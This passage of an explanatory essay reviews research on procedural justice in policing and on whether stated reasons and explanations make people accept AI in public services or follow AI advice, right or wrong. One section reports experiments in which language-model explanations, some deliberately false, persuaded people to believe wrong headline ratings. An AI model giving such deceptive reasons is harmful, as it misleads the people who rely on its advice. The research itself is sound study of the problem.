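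The generous ratings are harder to defend. Worden and McLean suspect that people see what they already expect from the police, since citizens with more trust in the police also rated the encounter as fairer. They measured that trust after the encounter, so their claim that it came first relies on earlier surveys that followed people over time. Much of the action also happened off camera, and coding errors would make the relationship look weaker than it was. Terpstra and van Wijck (2021), in *The Influence of Police Treatment and Decision-making on Perceptions of Procedural Justice*, add that only about 10% of people responded to the survey, two to five weeks after the encounter.

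Terpstra and van Wijck avoided some of these problems by studying police checks on moped drivers in two Dutch cities. Observers stood about seven metres away, and interviewers questioned the drivers immediately afterwards. Among the 218 drivers in the analysis, those who got fairer treatment did not rate it as fairer. But the average rating was 6.29 out of 7, and the observers recorded no disrespect, so there was little bad conduct for drivers to notice. In a commentary on the study, *Toward Measuring Objective Procedural Justice*, Trinkner (2023) says the study's conclusion challenges procedural justice theory, at least on the surface.

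### Trials that changed how police behave

In a trial, researchers can widen the difference in treatment and assign it at random. At half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, police used a script meant to make the stop fairer. The script lengthened the average stop from about 20 seconds to 97. Drivers who heard it thought the police were fairer, although only about 13% of all drivers returned the survey. A Turkish trial with speeding drivers also found higher ratings. A Scottish version of the Queensland trial found that the fairer treatment reduced drivers' satisfaction and their trust in the officers. Terpstra and van Wijck note that the extra time might affect ratings, whatever the officers say.

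*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* cites a review of 28 studies of police training. The odds that people reported fair treatment were 1.47 times as high when officers were trained. If half of people would otherwise report fair treatment, this would raise the share to about 60%. The review found no statistically significant effect on perceived legitimacy. People respond more clearly when the contrast is obvious. In the experiment reported in *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, participants judged how police treated someone else. Their average trust was 3.70 after fair treatment and 3.01 after unfair treatment.

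The best evidence that perceptions can follow real improvements is *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial at crime hot spots in several cities. Intensive training made officers fairer and less disrespectful. Arrests and crime also fell, and residents viewed the police more favourably on harassment and violence. Residents may have been responding to fewer arrests as much as to officers' manners, but either would be a good reason to think better of the police.

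Even so, these trials don't show whether fair treatment helps people recognise good decisions. Police in Queensland stopped drivers at random, so the drivers had no justified and unjustified stops to tell apart. Linda Skitka and David Houston came closer to a valid test by studying how people judge verdicts in criminal cases. People judged a verdict partly by whether the process had been fair when it was unclear whether the defendant was guilty, but when they had independent evidence that he was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair however good the trial had been.

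### False consciousness

If people judge by the process when they can't see the outcome, an authority can take advantage of this. MacCoun describes a colleague who watched lawyers negotiate a settlement without their clients. One lawyer feared that his client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her to an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims staff more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

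Critics call the result false consciousness, a term from Marxism. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, uses it for false beliefs that work against the interests of the people who hold them and help keep them disadvantaged. He thinks the focus on procedure encourages such beliefs in several ways. Procedures that look fair often aren't, and even when officials follow all the rules, the outcome may be settled in advance. Researchers also slide from finding that people care about procedure to suggesting that they should care about it more than about results. Fox adds that when prosecutors convict a corrupt judge, the public may conclude that the system works and stop asking whether its laws are just.

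Garry McCarthy, a former head of the Chicago police, wanted officers to explain each street stop respectfully, which he called "selling" it. Thacher (2019) reports in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that recorded stops roughly tripled in McCarthy's first two years. Milwaukee's police also stopped many more people, but their chief encouraged officers to give warnings instead of tickets and to search less. Politeness can make a stop less unpleasant, but it doesn't show whether the police should have made it. Thacher argues that higher compliance doesn't show this either, because people comply both when they are manipulated and when they willingly defer.

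Fox takes seriously the objection that scholars have no business telling people their beliefs are false, but replies that psychologists often help patients drop mistaken beliefs. MacCoun's more practical answer is to test beliefs that can be checked against facts. Researchers can ask claimants how often a hearing changes the decision and compare their guesses with the city's records, without having to decide what a just benefits system looks like. The students who felt in control of a final decision would fail such a test.

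The Schenectady findings count against the critics' claim that courtesy is a powerful way to pacify people, because the most courteous officers didn't earn much better ratings than the others. But people also rated mediocre officers generously, which fits a broader version of the criticism, that people assume authorities are fair before dealing with them. If so, politer officers would make little difference to the problem.

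### Fair procedure as evidence

Defenders of procedural justice can argue that respectful treatment is worth having for its own sake. If an officer insults a driver during a lawful stop, the driver still has grounds to complain. MacCoun also stresses that fair procedures help people with conflicting interests live together when some have to lose. Tyler has said that his theory does not address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities. In 1986, he and Kathleen McGraw wrote about the risk that people focus on their chance to speak and overlook how little control they have.

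The second defence is that a fair process often improves decisions. Thacher grants that defenders of procedural justice take it to include weighing the facts carefully and keeping personal bias out, as well as being polite. A caseworker who asks a claimant about the rent on her lease may discover that the tool misread it. People also seem to consider accuracy when they choose procedures. In a study by MacCoun and Tyler, citizens thought the traditional twelve-person jury was more accurate than the alternatives but preferred a cheaper procedure for shoplifting cases.

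How much a fair process should raise someone's trust depends on how often bad authorities use one too. Suppose a claimant believes that 70% of benefits offices decide well, and that 80% of the good offices hold hearings but only 40% of the bad ones do. If her office offers her a hearing, she should become about 82% confident that it decides well. But if bad offices learn that hearings keep claimants quiet, and 80% of them start holding hearings, the offer should leave her confidence at 70%. She would learn more from how many decisions the office has changed after a hearing.

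## Do stated reasons make people accept an organisation's use of AI?

A published document doesn't let a claimant speak, as a hearing does. Experiments on AI in public services suggest that written reasons can still raise trust and perceived legitimacy, although some find little or no effect. Most of these experiments kept the quality of the system constant, so they measure only how much people trust it, not whether that trust is accurate. In the few that varied quality, participants reacted strongly to some signs of a bad system and ignored others.

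Many of the experiments also tested explanations of single decisions, or of how an algorithm works, rather than reasons for adopting it. They are therefore only indirect evidence of how people respond to those reasons.

### Explanations from public offices

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge letters from public offices. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre near his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who wanted a place on a master's course. The researchers varied the reasons in the letters and whether an official or a computer had made the decision.

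In the daycare case, one letter refused the place without giving a reason. A second added a placebic explanation, that the office followed the "applicable regulations". A third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres. A causal version added that those centres were full. A counterfactual version said instead that the mother could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

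Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each reason raised the rating compared with a letter that gave none.

| Reason in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebic | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| General rule | +0.48 | +0.34 |
| Causal | +1.22 | +0.82 |
| Counterfactual | +1.10 | +0.74 |

Without reasons, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than human ones. A causal reason reduced the gap to 0.17. The content clearly mattered, but even an empty reason raised ratings about a quarter as much as a causal one for automated decisions, and almost half as much when an official had decided. When an official wrote to the student, the empty reason did about as well as the specific ones.

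Henning and Langenbach did not vary whether the decisions were correct. A letter saying that the daycare centres are full reads the same whether or not they are, and participants had no way to check. Their higher ratings are therefore evidence only about the level of trust, not its accuracy. Outside the experiment, a specific reason could improve accuracy more than a vague one, because the mother could ring the centres and ask.

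Two Dutch experiments found that the type of explanation mattered even less. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, built a mock version of a tool that the Dutch police use. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* says the real tool assesses reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. Participants described a case, received a recommendation, and decided whether to file a report.

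In Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' first experiment, 717 people took part. Some read how the system reaches its recommendations (a procedural explanation), some read the reasons for the particular recommendation (a rationale), and others read both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions for getting the result a citizen wants. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust, perhaps because citizens see that the government has made an effort.

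If they are right about the effort, people were responding to something a bad system can supply as easily as a good one. The experiments couldn't test this. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the work, states that every participant received the same recommendation, so nobody had both good and bad advice to compare. A fraud victim who followed a well-explained but mistaken recommendation might drop a valid complaint.

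*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can inspect it, and explainable if people can learn why it produced a result. The study found that explainability made automated decisions seem more trustworthy. *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) found the same effect in China. Unlike in the original, accessibility mattered too, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion.

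Both studies varied the kind of transparency but not the quality of the algorithm, so they also measure how much people trust it, not how accurate that trust is. Accessibility might still make trust more accurate in a way that an explanation can't, because an expert who inspects the algorithm may find a fault and report it. But citizens who trust a system because it is open to inspection benefit only if someone competent has inspected it.

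Hillo, Vento and Erkkila (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance*, surveyed 842 senior administrators and 3,245 citizens in Finland about automated decisions in child protection. Transparency about the algorithm and leaving discretion to a human each raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, but more among administrators. Administrators who judge by their own reactions might therefore overestimate how much a published explanation will reassure the public. The researchers did not vary how well the system protected children.

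People who use a tool at work may respond differently from the people it affects. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a mock predictive policing system and found that explanations did not affect their trust. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. This could protect them from bad advice when their judgement is good, but it also means a sound system would rarely correct their mistakes.

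### Experiments in which transparency did little

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, gave 929 people in Germany a more involving task than reading a letter. Participants believed that they and 40 others were testing an AI that allocated things such as work tasks, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences and waited for the result. There was no AI, and each participant got what they wanted in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

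Before each result, participants saw a blank screen, a short list of the factors that the AI considered, or a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The amount of explanation made no difference. Esch and colleagues used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect of explanation. For acceptance, the model without the effect fitted about 300 times better.

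Getting the desired result affected fairness ratings, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system more than any other single factor. People who got what they wanted even rated the procedure as fairer, although it was the same. Explanations did not soften the disappointment of a bad result, although the fair process effect predicts that they would. The researchers varied the outcome at random and did not vary the soundness of the system, so participants who trusted the AI more after a good result had no better reason to trust it than before.

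*Transparency Fallacy* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result among 234 people recruited through a platform for paid online tasks, about half of whom did such work daily. They used a mock platform and believed an algorithm was choosing short surveys for them. One group saw how long each survey would take and how many points it was worth. Another read how the algorithm matched people to surveys. A third got both kinds of information, and a fourth got neither.

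Workers who saw the times and points rated the fairness of the rewards at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.48 for those who did not, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Reading about the algorithm made almost no difference to ratings of how fairly the platform kept workers informed, which were 3.19 with the explanation and 3.17 without it. Those ratings were 3.61 among workers who got both the explanation and the times and points, but the test across all four groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Overall fairness ratings barely changed. The sample was smaller than the planned 280, so the experiment could have missed small effects. The experiment also kept the platform's quality constant.

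These results may conflict less with Henning and Langenbach's than they appear to. The German letters had a much larger effect when they dealt with the applicant's own case than when they stated a general rule. Esch and colleagues gave participants a general account of how the AI worked, as did the mock platform. If this explains the difference in results, explaining why an organisation uses AI may increase acceptance less than many of the experiments suggest, because it doesn't tell people why they got a particular result. However, a general account of the procedure raised trust in the Dutch police experiment, which is evidence against this interpretation.

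### Efficiency, risk and felt control

A deployer can usually choose among several true things to say about a system, and that choice affects how people respond. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in an experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, people did the work, as they do now, while in others AI took over routine tasks and the text described benefits such as greater efficiency.

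Each remaining description kept the benefits but added a paragraph about one structural risk. The government might become unable to function without the AI (dependency), people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions effectively (contestability), or nobody might be able to see how it reached them (assessability).

The efficiency reasons raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or by about 0.36 standard deviations. They also made people feel less in control. Average perceived loss of control rose by 0.36 points from 4.14 on a seven-point scale. Trust and a sense of control both support democratic government, and the researchers would have missed the damage to the second if they had asked only about trust.

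When the text mentioned a risk, trust fell below its level for human administration, even though participants had also read about the benefits. Perceived loss of control rose to about 5.4 for each of the three risks. Among people who read about dependency, 82% scored above the midpoint of that scale, compared with 45% for human administration. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

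The trust questions make the effect of the efficiency message harder to interpret. Participants said whether they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make "quick and good decisions". They had just been told that AI would make routine work more efficient, so some of the increase in trust may come from participants repeating the message. Neither question was about trust in the AI system itself.

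Wuttke and colleagues varied the message but not the performance of any actual system. The efficiency text left out whether citizens could appeal and whether the government could manage without AI, so the same system could fit both the favourable and the unfavourable description. A government that published only a system's benefits could gain trust that the system would lose if people also knew its drawbacks.

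The lower trust after reading about risks may well have been reasonable, since people have good reason to worry about a benefits system whose mistakes they can't challenge. But no reader was told that the government had dealt with a risk, for example by setting up an appeals office with the staff and power to reverse decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether readers would trust a well-governed system more than a badly governed one.

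Success stories can also raise acceptance without giving a fair picture of performance. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing a successful use of a police algorithm was linked to greater trust in the decision and, through that trust, to more support for police use of algorithms. A single success is very little evidence of how often an algorithm fails. A police force whose algorithm had 10 successes and 90 failures could still publish an accurate account of one success.

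### Experiments that varied quality

Acceptance can rise with a system's quality when people have a clear measure of that quality. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran a conjoint experiment in the UK in which participants judged systems for processing visa or parking permit applications, each with a different combination of features. High accuracy made people more willing to accept a system and made its procedure seem fairer. So did lower cost, an appeals process, greater transparency, keeping data private and the absence of private companies.

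More human involvement also tended to raise acceptance, but it did little to offset inaccuracy or high cost. For parking permits, people preferred limited human input to giving officials substantial discretion. These results count against the idea that human involvement reassures people enough to overlook a poor system. They don't settle whether transparency helps people tell accurate systems from inaccurate ones, because it may have raised acceptance of both equally.

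In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) varied whether companies' algorithms used defensible information. They ran nine surveys in the US, each with 384 to 538 people. Participants read about algorithms that chose advertisements or songs, removed videos, selected job applicants or decided insurance claims. In some surveys, they also read that the algorithm had partly used a person's race or the day of the week. Participants then used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

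The table gives average ratings for good and bad outcomes, with and without a right of appeal.

| Decision | No appeal mentioned | Appeal available |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33 | 36 |
| Bad outcome | −4 | 18 |
| Good outcome, algorithm partly used race | −34 | −25 |
| Bad outcome, algorithm partly used race | −44 | −33 |

A right of appeal made bad outcomes seem much more legitimate, which fits the research on fair procedures. But when people learned that an algorithm used race, their rating of a good outcome fell by 67 points, and a right of appeal restored only about 10 of those points. People also gave lower ratings to decisions that depended on the day of the week, so they objected to arbitrary information as well as to racial discrimination.

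These participants could tell better grounds for a decision from worse ones, and neither a good result nor a fair procedure distracted them for long. But Martin and Waldman presented the bad grounds to them as fact. A company is unlikely to announce that its hiring software partly relies on race, and may not know that it does. The experiment shows that people can use such information once they have it, but not whether a company's own account would ever provide it.

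Other safeguards did little to raise legitimacy ratings. In a survey that mentioned neither outcomes nor arbitrary information, participants rated decisions about 3 points lower on a 200-point scale when an outside firm audited the system every year than when the company only notified people that a computer had decided. An impact assessment or a professional overseeing the system lowered ratings by 6 to 7 points. These differences are small, and participants in another survey rated decisions slightly higher with audits than with notices.

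Participants may have been right not to give much credit for audits, because they were told that an audit took place but not what the auditors found. If a city says only that an outside firm checked its benefits tool, residents learn less than if it says the firm found 4 wrongful delays in every 100 honest claims. Residents would be right to ignore the first statement and let the second affect their trust.

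Companies' general claims about themselves seem to have more influence. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade fictional AI companies. Each person graded 27 descriptions after 13 practice ones. The descriptions varied in how much the company explained its technology, how it treated society and customers, which standards it followed, what data it used and how well its technology coped with complex environments.

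A company with the lowest level on every feature received a grade of about 2.9. Full explanations added 1.82 points, and selective explanations added 0.87. A company gained 1.52 points if it had a vision of how its technology would benefit society and took customers' feedback into account. Technology that could perform in a variety of complex environments added only 0.14. So a company that explained everything but had the least capable technology would score about 1.7 points higher than an otherwise identical company that explained nothing but had the most capable technology.

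Participants read that the company provided these explanations but never saw them. Prissé and colleagues suggest that explaining a technology in public inspires confidence, whether or not people understand it. As with the offer of a hearing, a willingness to explain is useful evidence only if companies with something to hide are less willing.

The small effect of performance should be interpreted with care, because participants never had to choose between a technology that works and one that fails. Even the least capable technology in the study could do its job in standard environments, and no description mentioned errors or harm. Prissé and colleagues think participants assumed that the AI would be good enough for their ordinary needs. Someone who wants an app for everyday questions has little reason to trust a company more because its product also works in unusual conditions.

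*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, a US study by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, tested a more serious warning on 4,198 adults. Participants read that their local sheriff's office or the FBI was considering an AI tool, either to predict where crime would occur or to detect misconduct by officers. All the descriptions mentioned critics' worries about errors and privacy. Half also included an admission that the agency did not yet have "enough resources and in-house expertise to fully use the new tool", though it hoped to in the future.

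The admission made almost no difference. On a five-point scale, it lowered trust in the FBI to use the tool responsibly by 0.02 points and raised trust in the sheriff by 0.01. The estimate for the FBI is precise enough that a fall of more than about 0.14 points is unlikely. People also remained about as willing to support the plan, pay taxes for it and share their personal data. Trust should normally have fallen, because an agency that lacks the staff to use a policing tool properly is less likely to use it well.

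More charitably, respondents may have assumed that the agency would wait until it had the expertise, or they may have given it credit for honesty. The comparison group read nothing about expertise, and some of its members may have already assumed that the agency had little. A statement that the agency had trained its staff and tested the tool would have provided a sharper contrast.

Which agency used the tool mattered more than what the agency admitted. Respondents trusted the sheriff 0.27 points more than the FBI, and party loyalty accounted for much of the difference. Republicans trusted the sheriff 0.64 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Local knowledge doesn't replace the skill to run the tool, though sheriffs may know their communities better, which would be a reason to trust them. Yet respondents were no more concerned about a sheriff's lack of expertise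 than about the FBI's.

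## Do explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad?

People may find an explanation of a single piece of advice easier to use than a general warning about an agency's lack of expertise, because they can compare the explanation with the case in front of them. Researchers test whether such explanations help by giving people both good and bad advice, with and without reasons. In most of these experiments, explanations made people follow the advice more, even when it was wrong. Explanations can help people catch mistakes by making the advice easier to check, but people don't always check it.

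### Empty reasons

The idea that people will accept almost any reason comes largely from a photocopier study. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to make copies in a New York university library and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

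| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

In a study by Langer and colleagues, an empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when it was large. The researchers thought people asked for a small favour were following a habit of saying yes whenever they were given any reason. A decision about someone's rent is more like a large favour, so the study offers little evidence that claimants would accept an empty reason from the city.

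Even the small-favour result is uncertain, because it depends on 14 people agreeing instead of 9. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, puts the standard error of this 33-point difference at 14 points. The evidence that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is weaker still, with a difference of 33 points and a standard error of 19. One of the two experimenters also knew the study's hypothesis.

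A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not find the effect. People were more willing to give way to someone who felt sick than to someone who just didn't want to wait, so they seem to have listened to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made their original study famous.

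In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned what the app would calculate from those details and how certain its recommendation was.

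Nobody in the group without an explanation chose the salad, but four people did in each of the other groups. The groups given explanations also rated their trust higher. The groups were too small for these differences to show much. If empty explanations had no effect, and four of the 20 people given either an empty explanation or none chose the salad, all four would be in the same group of ten by chance about 9% of the time. Eiband and colleagues did not test their results statistically, and all the participants had a background in IT.

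The salad also wasn't clearly good or bad advice, since the mother's dislike of it could reasonably outweigh a small difference in calories. People's reasons are more informative than their choices. Five of those who saw real explanations turned the salad down because the alternatives were nearly as good. Three of those who saw empty explanations said they had too little information to overrule the mother. The real explanations helped some people weigh the options, although the same number chose the salad in both groups.

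Henning and Langenbach's much larger experiment with letters from German public offices is better evidence that empty reasons have some effect, although specific reasons usually had a larger one.

### False reasons

People who read carefully can tell when a reason is empty, but a specific false reason is more dangerous because it may convince even them.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from GPT-3, an early language model, and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. Everyone got some correct and some incorrect feedback.

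Incorrect labels misled people more when they came with false reasons, but the labels alone had the larger effect. An incorrect label raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding a false reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, an incorrect label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a false reason lowered it by another 0.72.

False reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can raise her rating by only one point after reading honest reasons, but can lower it by three after reading false ones.

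A false reason persuaded participants less if it didn't logically support its conclusion. But a valid argument can start from a false premise. "The tool never delays honest claims, and your claim is honest, so the tool won't delay it" is valid, but its conclusion may be false if the tool does delay honest claims. A claimant needs facts about the tool to find that mistake. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better at resisting the incorrect feedback.

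An earlier experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, who also ran the university dropout study, seems to point the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), they asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the answers of a fake AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also read bogus explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song's lyrics.

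Seven of the 40 people who read the explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't read any. Yet those who read them reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for those who didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire.

The group that read explanations had also done better before seeing any of the AI's answers (70% correct, compared with 63%), so they had more reason to keep their own answers. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that bogus explanations discourage people from adopting an AI's answers. Some explanations praised things like the singer's delivery, and nobody pointed this out, although participants knew that the AI had only the lyrics, artist and country.

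Bogus explanations had a clearer effect when people could not easily judge the answers. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 people to predict things like whether a patient was at risk of a stroke or whether water was safe to drink. The system gave them random answers, half of them right. When participants disagreed with it at first, explanations roughly doubled the odds that they would switch to its answer, though the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). Explanations also raised people's stated trust and their confidence in their final answers.

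The explanations contained no invented figures. One stated that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk of a stroke. But it didn't give the number of people compared, and the system hadn't used the comparison to reach its answer. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported an answer, the software left out the percentage and instead listed details that might have changed the prediction.

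### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she holds up an honest claim because the tool gave it a high score. She makes an error of omission if she misses a false claim because the tool didn't flag it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission when they didn't notice their ship was off course.

Experiments on explanations mostly test errors of commission, because the AI always gives an answer and people decide whether to follow it. Explanations of single outputs are less useful against errors of omission. The city pays low-scoring claims at once, so no caseworker would read an explanation of why the tool let a false claim through. To find these mistakes, someone has to check a sample of the claims the tool did not flag.

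### Medical students and AI diagnoses

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports an experiment with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school. For each of 15 clinical cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and divided the points again. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

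About half of the students got only GPT-4o's advice. The others also got an explanation, such as a list of symptoms that fit the recommended diagnosis. GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis after seeing its advice.

| GPT-4o's advice | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
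| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations therefore helped when GPT-4o was right and did harm when it was wrong. They most helped students who had started with the wrong diagnosis. After correct advice, these students gave the right diagnosis 75% of the time on average without an explanation and 88% with one.

Wrong advice did the most harm to students who had been right. Before GPT-4o contradicted them, they rated the correct diagnosis about 80% likely on average. This fell to 36% when the wrong advice came without an explanation and to 21% when it came with one. As in the headline experiment, the advice itself lowered the figure more than adding an explanation did.

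The experiment's 3,855 decisions are not independent, because each student made 15 of them. The cases also came from a test bank, whereas a doctor on a ward could examine the patient again or order another test before deciding whether to believe the AI.

### Checking the net gain

In their introduction, Khanna and colleagues report that explanations added 4.3 points when GPT-4o was right, cost 4.6 points when it was wrong, and produced a net gain of 3.2 points. These numbers don't fit together. Weighting the two effects by how often GPT-4o was right and wrong gives a smaller gain:

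0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points

The 3.2 comes from different estimates in the results section, where a statistical model puts the effects at +6.0 and −4.4 points:

0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 ≈ 3.2 points

The raw averages in the table give 3.3, so about 3.2 is probably right and the effects in the introduction are probably wrong. The draft also has mistakes in its results for smaller groups. Among students who were more accurate but less confident than most, explanations added 3.6 points when GPT-4o was right and subtracted 12.4 when it was wrong. The net effect is a loss of about 0.7 points, but the draft reports a gain of 1.0.

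The overall gain depends on GPT-4o being right most of the time. If explanations still added 6.0 points to accuracy when its advice was right and subtracted 4.4 when it was wrong, they would lower average accuracy once GPT-4o was right in fewer than about 42% of cases. If each point lost to wrong advice did three times as much harm as a point gained from right advice did good, explanations would do net harm once GPT-4o was right in fewer than about 69% of cases.

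### "Perceived accuracy"

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students thought GPT-4o was. They inferred this from how far the students changed their minds, rather than asking them directly.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has appendicitis, and GPT-4o then recommends that diagnosis. If she treats GPT-4o as 73.4% accurate and assumes that its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, her new probability should be:

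(0.30 × 0.734) ÷ (0.30 × 0.734 + 0.70 × 0.266 ÷ 4) ≈ 83%

If she goes up to 92% instead, she is acting as if GPT-4o were about 87% accurate, which is its perceived accuracy for her in this case. The averages were as follows.

| GPT-4o's advice | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Explanations mostly raised students' trust in GPT-4o's advice. Perceived accuracy rose by 4.3 points when the advice was right and by 3.4 points when it was wrong. If explanations had helped students tell good advice from bad, perceived accuracy would have fallen when the advice was wrong. Students gave more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, but explanations barely widened the gap, from 8.1 to 9.0 points.

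The draft counts any trust in GPT-4o above 73% as overreliance, which is too harsh. GPT-4o's 73.4% accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases, so a student who sees that the symptoms fit the recommended diagnosis well has good reason to trust that recommendation more. The students also knew only that GPT-4o's accuracy was above 70%, which could have meant 88%. Finally, the method assumes that students revise their beliefs as probability theory requires, so a student who overreacts to all new evidence would seem to overrate GPT-4o even if she didn't.

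Showing the AI's uncertainty gave students some protection from wrong advice. When GPT-4o was wrong, students who saw a single recommended diagnosis gave the correct one 10.4% of the time on average, while those who saw probabilities for several diagnoses did so 18.2% of the time. With explanations, students' accuracy fell to 7.3% and 11.6%, respectively. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a plausible explanation made an uncertain answer seem more certain than it was.

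Explanations from other people may be more helpful than an AI's. Khanna and colleagues cite work by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, who found that when people explained their answers to each other, true information spread more than false information. A main reason was that people gave richer explanations for correct answers. An AI's explanations of right and wrong diagnoses differ much less in richness, so readers have fewer clues about which to believe.

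### Explanations that should have exposed a mistake

Medical students may sometimes lack the knowledge to find the flaw in an explanation. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) used flaws that were easier to find. In the study, 218 people judged how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an AI system's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low.

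Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how features such as work experience and English skills had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were also too low and contradicted the CV on the same page. One chart showed an applicant's above-average final grade as a serious weakness. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to help people notice such mistakes.

In this experiment, explanations made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Participants could tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones to some extent. They trusted the system more after accurate scores (2.97 out of 5) than after inaccurate ones (2.53), and their own ratings were on average about 15 points away from the accurate scores and 27 points away from the inaccurate ones. But people who saw the explanatory charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, while the charts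 made little difference when the scores were accurate.

A survey would have missed the problem, because the charts hardly affected people's trust in the system or how competent they thought it was, although they did make people feel that they understood it better. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. Every inaccurate score was also too low by the same proportion, while a real system might make smaller mistakes in both directions. About 40% of participants had experience selecting applicants, but accounting for this did not change the main results.

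### Making advice cheap to check

Some explanations help people resist bad advice. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a well-known example in which software recognised wolves in photographs by the snow behind them. Once people saw this explanation, they trusted the software less. They were right to, because the software would probably fail on a wolf in a green field or a dog in the snow.

Sadeghi and colleagues think results differ between studies partly because some answers are easier to check than others. For example, a line drawn through a maze is easy to follow even when the maze is hard to solve. They also draw on work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who compare the effort of using an explanation with the effort of doing the task. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, and both are hard, people are more likely to accept the AI's answer without doing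 either.

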